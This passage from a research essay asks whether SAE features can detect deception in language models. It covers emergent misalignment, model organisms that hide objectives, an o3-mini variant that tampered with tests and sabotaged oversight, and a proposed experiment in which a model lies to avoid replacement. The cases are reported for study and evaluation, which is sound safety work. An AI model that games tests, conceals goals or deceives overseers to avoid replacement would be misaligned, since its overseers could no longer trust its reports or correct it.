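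Across the models and subjects, 17 to 35 per cent of the harmful copies' answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 per cent of the harmless copies' answers. In all four models, the features that became more active in the harmful copies included some for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. But most of the 200 features whose activity rose or fell the most had no obvious connection to alignment.

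The researchers chose 126 features to steer, mainly by their labels, and 25 of them made an aligned model misaligned. The table gives the highest misalignment rate that steering produced in each model with no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

| Model | Strongest feature | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
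| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 27% |

Only the Qwen feature is close to being a deception feature, and it had the weakest effect of the four. In Gemma 3, steering caused much more misalignment than harmful training did, so steering can't simply have reproduced what the training did.

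The labels evidently carried some information about what the features could cause, although about four in five of the features chosen by label did not make the models misaligned. For comparison, Vetter and colleagues steered with random features from the same 200 that had risen most. In Gemma 2, the highest misalignment rate averaged 0.06 per cent for random features and 4.63 per cent for those chosen by label. The results for Llama and Qwen were similar.

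Steering could also reverse misalignment. In Llama, amplifying a feature for statements about the assistant's role reduced the medical copy's misalignment rate from 22.9 per cent to 1.7 per cent. But the features that caused the most misalignment were not always effective at removing it. The strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to realign the harmful copies across all three subjects.

### Searching for a hidden objective

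In all these experiments, the researchers knew what was wrong with the models. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game was a harder test because Anthropic did not tell the teams investigating the model its objective. It had trained a model organism, a model deliberately given a known flaw, to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that some teams used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. The features gave investigators leads to check against other evidence, but their activity alone did not prove misalignment.

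Researchers later released an open version of this organism, based on Llama 3.3 70B. An independent researcher used it to look for features that distinguish concealment from confession, comparing 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts. In each pair, one response hid the objective and the other admitted it. The researcher reported that 43 of 65,536 features were significantly more active on the concealing responses, after correcting for the number of features tested.

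Of the two features described in most detail, one responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and the other to praise for the user's question followed by a change of subject. Both patterns are plausible ways to evade a question, but neither feature was obviously about deception, because honest assistants use these patterns too.

The researcher also did not measure the features while the model was concealing anything. Instead, the researcher ran pairs of already written responses through the model without the prompt. The features may therefore have responded to differences in the text, as they would in any similar model. To check this, the researcher repeated the measurement on the original Llama model, which had not been trained to conceal an objective. The table gives the difference in average strength between concealing and confessing responses for four features, the last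 of which was not among the 43.

| Feature | Model organism | Original Llama | Extra difference in the organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.017 | about 0 | about 0.017 |
| Stock phrases about being an AI | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Praise, then deflection | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 57634 | 0.017 | 0.028 | −0.011 |

The organism differs from the original model only in the last column. About half the difference between responses for the praise feature existed before the deceptive training, and the gap for feature 57634 was larger in the original model. A difference between responses therefore does not by itself show a difference between models, because even a perfectly honest model would represent a lie and a confession differently.

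Feature 33404 is the most interesting of the four because its difference appeared only after training. However, the response pairs seem to come from the data used to train the organism to conceal its objective, so the feature might reflect the model's familiarity with those texts rather than a general tendency to conceal things. Testing it on new questions, with responses the organism wrote itself, would help distinguish these explanations.

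### When training changes what a feature does

Comparing a feature's activity in two models is informative about their behaviour only if the feature has a similar effect in both. Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview cast doubt on this assumption, because features' effects often changed during post-training and showed no clear correlation with shifts in activity.

Suppose a feature has an average strength of 2, and each unit adds 0.3 to the model's preference for a deceptive answer, for a total of 0.6. After post-training, its average strength is 4 but each unit adds only 0.1, for a total of 0.4. The feature is now twice as active but contributes less to deception.

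Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a feature's activity had shifted and how well it steered the model, even after very brief training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* fits this pattern. It numbers features from the largest increase in activity to the smallest. The ten features that controlled misalignment best were the toxic persona feature, which was number 10, and nine others numbered between 31 and 573, so none of the nine features that increased most was among them.

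Shifts in activity can still be useful. A feature that ranks in the top 1,000 of 2.1 million has shifted a lot, and a ranking can narrow the search even if it doesn't predict the order of the features at the top. But an increase in a deception feature's activity doesn't measure how much more deceptive a model has become.

The OpenAI experiments also suited this method unusually well. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples leaves most of a model intact, so the features are likely to mean much the same before and after. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders. It is also unclear what the aligned model should look like, since different kinds of alignment training affect a model's internals differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compared six training methods on three small models and found that even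 the same method could change the features differently in different models.

One of those methods, ORPO, severely damaged a Llama model, whose average score on a conversation test fell from 6.33 to 2.12. The feature the researchers were tracking also became much less active. That feature was unrelated to deception, but a deception feature could become less active for the same reason, making the damaged model look more honest. Researchers who compare feature activity should therefore check that both models can still do ordinary tasks.

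### Do model organisms resemble real misalignment?

A model that develops misaligned aims without anyone intending it might look very different from one that researchers misaligned on purpose. Emergent misalignment is also easy to remove. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. A model trying to protect a hidden goal might be harder to correct, and its features might not stand out as clearly.

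The experiments also rely heavily on text written by language models. When the OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, including vulnerable code and wrong answers to maths problems, fewer than 1 per cent of its answers were misaligned unless it had also become noticeably incoherent. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models.

Vetter and colleagues had similar results with web documents that strongly activated the harmful features, such as stories about villains. Fine-tuning on lightly edited versions produced at most 4.6 per cent misalignment, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, with the same documents as inspiration, produced up to 10.4 per cent misalignment with less than 10 per cent incoherence. Pairs inspired by random documents produced only 4.0 per cent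 in the same model, so the harmful content mattered too. It is not yet known whether the question-and-answer pairs had a stronger effect than the edited documents because of their format or because of something about how language models write.

These results make it risky to assume that the toxic persona feature would detect misalignment from other sources. Model organisms are still useful for ruling out bad methods. If a supposed deception feature can't distinguish a model trained to deceive from its honest counterpart, there is little reason to trust it on a model whose alignment is unknown. Success is weaker evidence that the feature is reliable, because it may detect only the effects of that kind of training.

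Some misalignment in these studies arose less artificially. The OpenAI researchers describe two versions of a model in the o3-mini family that were trained on the same programming tasks through reinforcement learning. The grader for one did not detect when the model tampered with the tests, and by the end of training this version cheated about 80 per cent of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat. The version that cheated also became more likely to claim answers from tools it didn't have and to sabotage oversight, although nobody had given it examples of either.

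The o3-mini pair is a more realistic example of accidental misalignment than a model trained on thousands of deliberately bad answers. But the search that found the deception feature used GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic examples of cheating. Running the same search on this pair would show whether a deception feature also becomes more active, and has the same effect, in a model that learned to cheat by itself.

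## The causal tests that would support a claim of misalignment

Matched pairs of models are useful when researchers already know which one is misaligned. For a model whose alignment is unknown, they need a test they can run on that model alone. The most direct test is to give the model a reason to lie, see whether it lies more often, and measure how much of the increase depends on its deception features. Published experiments include most parts of this test, but none appears to combine them all.

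Suppose a model enters delivery records for a warehouse, and its log shows that it got three wrong. A manager asks whether it made any errors. The prompt adds that the manager will decide whether to replace the model. In one version the manager decides after reading the answer, and in the other, before. The prompts differ by one word, but a lie can protect the model from replacement only in the "after" version.

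| Step | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Choose the features and write down the prediction before testing | The researchers tried so many features that one was bound to fit |
| Change only whether a lie pays | The features respond to the topic or wording of the prompt |
| Check that the model knows the truth | The false answer is a mistake |
| Set the features to strengths they reach naturally | The intervention created the behaviour |
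| Compare with other changes of the same size | Any disturbance would have had the same effect |
| Repeat in unrelated situations, including some that don't look like tests | The result is a quirk of one prompt, or a performance for testers |

### Choosing the features in advance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent activity in its brain because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has this weakness and others that are harder to fix.

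*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that testing interventions on 512 features without correcting for multiple comparisons inflates false positives. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, 512 features with no effect would produce about 26 false positives, and a million would produce about 50,000.

Researchers should choose the feature family using one set of situations and test it on another. They should first discard any feature that a few inserted words can activate, then write down what they expect, for example that resetting the family will cut lying by at least 10 percentage points without making the model worse at reading its log.

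Researchers should also decide beforehand what an intermediate result would mean. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) did this for a simple task in GPT-2, completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The plan distinguished features that are necessary for producing the right name, features that only contribute, and features that have no effect. Removing one feature weakened the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits, but the model was still right on 98 per cent of prompts after fifteen were removed together, so the features contributed without being necessary. The features most selective for a name also tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56), so selectivity alone is a poor way to choose the set of features to test.

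### Changing only whether a lie pays

Several experiments have varied the incentive to lie while keeping the topic fixed. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) did this with threats, using 5,497 factual statements on topics such as cities, animals and inventions. *Representations in Motion* (2026) used pairs of role-playing prompts, one with a strong incentive to lie and one without. Neither prompt told the model to lie.

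Threats and incentives also add words to the prompt, though, and a feature might respond to those words. A game in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) avoids most of this problem by changing the order of events. In the original version, the model sends another player a message before both of them act. In the altered version, the other player acts before the message arrives, so a misleading message has no immediate benefit. The "before" and "after" prompts in the warehouse example use the same idea.

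A third version would help separate deception from high stakes. In this version, the manager replaces any model that reports no errors, assuming it is hiding some. The stakes are the same as in the "after" version, but now the model can avoid replacement by truthfully reporting its errors. Features that are equally active in both versions probably track the threat of replacement.

Sometimes the incentive has little effect on behaviour. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) added an explicit motive to otherwise neutral questions, and its score for deceptive behaviour changed only slightly in Gemma 2 9B and inconsistently in GPT-4o. If lying doesn't increase, there is no change in behaviour for the features to explain. Researchers should report that result rather than keep increasing the pressure until the model lies. A model that doesn't respond to one incentive might still respond to another,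 so the result is reassuring only about the incentive tested.

Telling the model to lie would produce more lies, but it would mostly measure obedience.

### Knowing when a model is deceiving

The test also needs a way to recognise a lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) has a good procedure for excluding honest mistakes. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, casts the model as a customer-service agent whose employer would save money by denying customers what they are owed. For each case:

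1. The model reads the policy and the customer's record, and answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. There is no customer present and no business incentive.
2. If it answers correctly, the case counts towards the deception score.
3. The model then talks to a simulated customer, with a private business objective that favours denial but never mentions lying.
4. Another language model judges whether the agent made a false claim, and must quote the exact words.

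A version without the incentive gives the baseline rate of false claims. Denying the request is correct in 48 of the 112 cases, and these cases test whether the judge mistakes every refusal for a lie. The knowledge check covers only the customer's entitlement, so if the agent invents a fee, the check doesn't show that it knew the fee was false.

A model that passes a knowledge check in one conversation may not hold the same belief in another. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about its identity. If so, its answers weren't lies.

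Actions can provide better evidence of what information a model has. If the warehouse model reports no errors and then corrects the three wrong entries without mentioning them, it had evidently detected them. Smith and colleagues point out that in ordinary conversation a model takes no actions that could contradict its words, so they suggest studying models that use tools or work on longer tasks.

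A model might knowingly say something false without trying to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. In the warehouse example, the prompt could say that the manager has already seen the log. A model trying to create a false belief would then have little reason to lie, whereas one with a habit of reporting success would still report it.

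Some of the test cases should involve lies that researchers identified from the model's actions alone. A model's written reasoning sometimes includes an explicit intention to deceive, which is usually enough to establish that it is lying. But if every labelled lie were identified this way, researchers couldn't tell whether their features tracked deception in general or only deception made explicit in the reasoning.

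Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers do not yet have the examples of strategic deception they would need to evaluate a detector, and that none of the proposed workarounds is enough by itself. This is a serious problem for this procedure too, but varying the incentive makes it more manageable. Researchers can test whether the model makes more false statements about facts it demonstrably knows when lying is rewarded, and fewer when the listener can't be fooled. They would expect this pattern from strategic deception, and they can establish it without settling what the model believes in any deeper sense.

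### Measuring how much passes through the features

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. A standard example is a drug that gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. Aspirin is the mediator, and its effect on their health is part of the drug's total effect.

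*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines gender bias in language models. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find which neurons were responsible, the researchers kept the word "nurse" but gave selected neurons the values they would have had if the word had been "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the indirect effect of those neurons. In one test on a small GPT-2, intervening on ten of the 144 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) had the same effect as intervening on all of them.

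Mediation is easier to measure in a model than in a person, because anyone with access to a model's weights can run it on the same text with and without an intervention, while medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), for example, measured mediation using pairs of arithmetic questions that differed only in their numbers.

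For deception, the cause is the incentive, the mediator is the family of deception features, and the outcome is the rate of lying. Let $Y(a, b)$ be that rate when the prompt has incentive $a$ and the features have the strengths they would reach under incentive $b$, where 1 means that a lie pays and 0 means that it doesn't. Then:

$$\text{total effect} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$$

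$$\text{effect through the features} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$

To measure $Y(1,0)$, researchers first run the "before" prompt and record the strength $f_i^{0}$ of each feature in the family at each token. They then run the "after" prompt and change the model's activity to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{i \in S} \big(f_i^{0} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where *S* is the family. The tokens line up because the prompts differ by a single word. Once the model begins to answer, the two texts may diverge, so the simplest design changes the features only up to that point. Invented results might look like this:

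| Prompt | Deception features | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| A lie doesn't pay | Unchanged | 5% |
| A lie pays | Unchanged | 40% |
| A lie pays | Set to their strengths when a lie doesn't pay | 15% |
| A lie pays | Unchanged, but with an equally large random change to the activity | 38% |

The incentive raises lying by 35 percentage points. Resetting the features removes 25 of those points, so about 71 per cent of the incentive's effect passes through this family of features. The rest of the effect, 10 points, arises in some other way. The random change removes only 2 points, so a disturbance of that size is a poor explanation for the drop.

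With 100 conversations in each condition, the 25-point drop would have a margin of sampling error of about 12 points. With 1,000, the margin would be about 4 points, still too wide to distinguish the 2-point effect of the random change from zero.

Researchers can also run the intervention in reverse, using the "before" prompt and setting the features to their strengths from the "after" prompt. This gives $Y(0,1)$, and $Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$ is the version of the indirect effect that Vig and colleagues measured. It need not equal 25 points. If lying rose only from 5 to 12 per cent, the features would account for 25 points when the model has an incentive to lie but 7 when it doesn't. One possible reason is that the features represent concealment as an option, which the model seldom takes without an incentive. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects in GPT-2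 added up to roughly the total, because the network has so many interactions. This may not hold for lying, so both versions of the indirect effect are worth reporting.

The recorded strengths all occur naturally, unlike strengths of five or ten times a feature's maximum. Their combination with the text may still be unnatural, because the text gives the model a reason to lie while the features are set as if it had none. As a check, researchers could move the features only halfway. If lying fell to between 40 and 15 per cent, the gradual change would make it less likely that the full intervention had just broken something.

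### How the example could mislead without controls

#### Random directions and neutral features

If the random change had reduced lying to 17 per cent instead of 38, nearly all of the apparent effect of the deception features could have come from disturbing the model. The random change has to be as large as the change to the deception features, and matching the number of features isn't enough.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows that SAE features that track truth may have little effect on a model's answers. The researchers told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions incorrectly. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with a linear probe that tracks whether a statement is true, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features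 that ranked highly on both changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent.

Most SAE features are inactive at any given token, so removing a random set may change almost nothing. In this experiment, the random removals had a near-zero effect on the model's next-token predictions, so they are weak evidence that a larger disturbance would have been harmless. The comparison with the probe's own features is more informative, because removing those features changed far fewer answers even though they were relevant to truth.

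A random direction of the right size is a fairly weak control, since the model may ignore most directions. Neutral features that respond to the prompt are a stronger one. Suppose that resetting a family of features about managers and deadlines by the same amount reduced lying to 18 per cent. The result for the deception features would no longer be distinctive, because the model might lie less after any change that made the workplace less prominent.

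#### Refusals, competence and biased answers

A lower rate of lying doesn't imply a higher rate of honesty. These two invented results both reduce lying from 40 to 15 per cent:

| | Lies | Honest answers | Refusals and nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 40% | 58% | 2% |
| The model becomes more honest | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| The model stops answering | 15% | 58% | 27% |

Researchers need to score refusals separately, especially since changing a feature can prevent bad behaviour by making the model refuse. They also need a separate score for competence, which they can measure by asking the model to summarise the log or answer unrelated questions while the intervention is in place.

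Fluent and valid answers also aren't enough to show that an intervention has made a model more honest. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the model still answered "True" or "False" every time after they removed 16 features. But across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy did not improve. The intervention had pushed the model towards answering "False" and had not restored its honesty.

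The same thing could happen in the warehouse if the honest answer to "Did you make any errors?" is always yes, because any change that makes the model say yes more often will appear to reduce lying. Half of the logs should therefore contain no errors. A model that has become more honest will still answer no for those logs, while one that has only become biased toward yes will report errors it never made.

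#### Whether the model still understands the situation

The feature family might include a feature that represents the fact that the manager will decide after the model answers. Resetting it would remove the model's reason to lie, so the model would lie less even if the feature had nothing to do with deception. The family might also include a feature that represents the errors themselves, and resetting that one could lead the model to give a false answer by mistake.

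While the intervention is in place, researchers should ask the model, in a setting where it has no reason to lie, whether it made any errors and whether its answer could affect the manager's decision. If it can no longer answer correctly, the features carry information about the situation, and the 25-point effect is weak evidence of deception.

#### The whole family at once

If a larger dictionary has split concealment into five features, resetting one of them might reduce lying only from 40 to 35 per cent, while resetting all five together reduces it to 15 per cent. Testing one feature alone would then suggest that 5 of the 35 points pass through concealment, when the correct figure is 25. Adding up the five separate effects might not give the right answer either. Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of attention heads on gender bias added up to within about 11 per cent of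 their joint effect. But if the features are redundant, like the two described earlier that could each produce the same lie, every separate effect could be close to zero even when the joint effect is large.

### Repeating the test in other situations

A result from a test set in a warehouse might not hold in other settings. In KnownLieBench, the 18 models' rates of deception varied substantially across eight areas, including airline refunds, health insurance, vehicle recalls and debt collection. These are all customer-service jobs, so a claim about how a model treats its developers would also need tests in which it reports on its own code, experiments or mistakes.

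Each new situation requires intervening on the feature again, as well as measuring its activity again. When Munigety tried unfamiliar words, new names and rephrased sentences, the features' activity patterns held up better than their effects on the answer, which became much weaker. A deception feature could similarly be active during lies in ten different settings but affect the lies in only two.

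Some of the situations should give the model no reason to suspect a test. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the person who wrote a prompt probably had. It very often guessed AI safety researcher or AI engineer for prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK, but seldom for prompts from real users. A model that recognises a test may lie because it takes the prompt as an invitation to role-play, or tell the truth because it expects someone to check.

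Researchers can start from records of real work and change only the detail that makes lying advantageous. They can then ask a separate copy of the model how realistic each prompt seems, although the question may make it more suspicious. If lying disappears in the most realistic prompts, role-play becomes a more likely explanation for the lying in the others. If lying is more common in the most realistic prompts, the usual tests may underestimate how often the model lies. No method can guarantee that a capable model hasn't noticed it is being tested.

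### What a pass would establish

The rise in lying from 5 to 40 per cent would be a serious finding even without intervening on any features. Once the researchers had excluded mistakes, habits and role-play as explanations, it would show that the model tends to deceive people in those circumstances when doing so is to its advantage. The intervention would also show that the deception features contribute to this behaviour at strengths they reach naturally. Their activity would then be more useful as evidence of deception in similar cases where nobody can check the model's answers.

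Suppose that half of all models disposed to deceive in such circumstances would pass the whole test, compared with 2 per cent of other models. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 25 and raise a 5 per cent probability to about 57 per cent. These numbers are invented, and researchers could estimate the real ones only by running the procedure on models with known flaws and on their honest counterparts. Finding a mechanism of deception in an honest model would show that the procedure was faulty.

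Passing such a test would not establish that the model has a lasting goal, such as avoiding replacement. The model might instead have learned to give managers good news whenever their decision depends on it. Smith and colleagues explain that we can often infer what an agent wants from what it believes and does, but with language models we are usually unsure about the beliefs too. To investigate a goal, researchers would have to vary what the model stands to gain. If a model lied to avoid replacement, gave up other rewards to avoid it, and used other methods when it could not lie, it would be a much better candidate for having that goal.

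Passing the test would also not show how the model behaves outside the situations tested. If resetting the features had no effect, the model would still be lying in 40 per cent of conversations, so the researchers would have no reason to think it honest.

### Lower standards for monitoring

One objection is that this standard is too high for everyday use. A company that monitors millions of conversations can't run a mediation experiment on each one, and it may only need to know which transcripts to read.

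The evidence a decision needs depends on the consequences of getting it wrong. Munigety illustrates this with an imagined system that drafts replies to customers and makes errors in 2 per cent of them. A missed error costs $50, and a false alarm costs $0.42. Without monitoring, 1,000 replies would contain 20 errors and cost $1,000. With the best threshold for the feature-based monitor, the expected cost was $8.96. These costs are assumptions, and the underlying task was a simple one with names, performed by GPT-2, so real savings would probably be much smaller.

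At those costs, a flag is worth reviewing if the chance of an error is above about 0.8 per cent. The hypothetical detector described earlier, whose flags were right about 7 per cent of the time, would be well above that threshold. The feature also doesn't need to cause the deception, as long as researchers know how often it is active in harmless transcripts.

If withdrawing a model by mistake were as harmful as leaving a deceptive one in use, withdrawal would be justified only if the probability that the model was deceptive were above 50 per cent. Smith and colleagues think that pausing deployment also requires evidence that the detector works, particularly when there is no clear evidence from the model's behaviour. A cluster of confirmed flags could justify intermediate steps, such as restricting the model's permissions during further tests, well before anyone had demonstrated a mechanism.

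High-stakes decisions need stronger evidence than low-stakes ones. A feature that is good enough for choosing which transcripts to review may not be good enough to support a public claim that the model is misaligned.

### Whether SAE features are the right unit

Another objection is that these tests might target the wrong components. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys interpretability research as a search for the best units to intervene on, and SAE features are only one candidate.

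Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that ordinary SAEs may learn more about the structure of their training text than about how the model works, because they have to reconstruct even activity that hardly affects the output. Braun and colleagues instead trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activity. At similar accuracy in GPT-2, these SAEs needed about 28 to 37 active features per token on average, compared with 69 for ordinary SAEs.

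They also cite earlier work in which a significant part of some causal effects passed through the SAE's reconstruction error. In the worked example, then, the 10 points that bypass the feature family might still involve a representation of deception, in activity that the SAE failed to capture. The 25 points measure the contribution of these particular features, and the total contribution of everything in the model that represents deception could be larger.

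This is a good reason to test other units to the same standard. Researchers could replace the feature family with a probe's direction or a group of attention heads, and keep the same prompts, knowledge checks and controls. They could then make changes of equal size to each one and compare how many of the 35 points each accounts for.

The existing evidence doesn't clearly favour SAE features, attention heads or probes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* found no overall advantage for SAE features in detecting deception, but they improved some scores when a model faced a harmful request. In Munigety's experiment, the effect of an important attention head survived rephrasing much better than the effects of the SAE features. Probes can also fail. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the truth probe changed only 6.1 per cent of answers, while removing 16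 features chosen for both alignment and activity changed 17.6 per cent.

Finding features or directions that distinguish lies from true statements is now fairly routine. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) identifies a few "deception-associated" SAE features and lists the lack of causal interventions among its limitations. Such features, whatever method is used to find them, remain only candidate evidence of misalignment until researchers run those interventions on models that have an incentive to lie rather than an instruction to do so.
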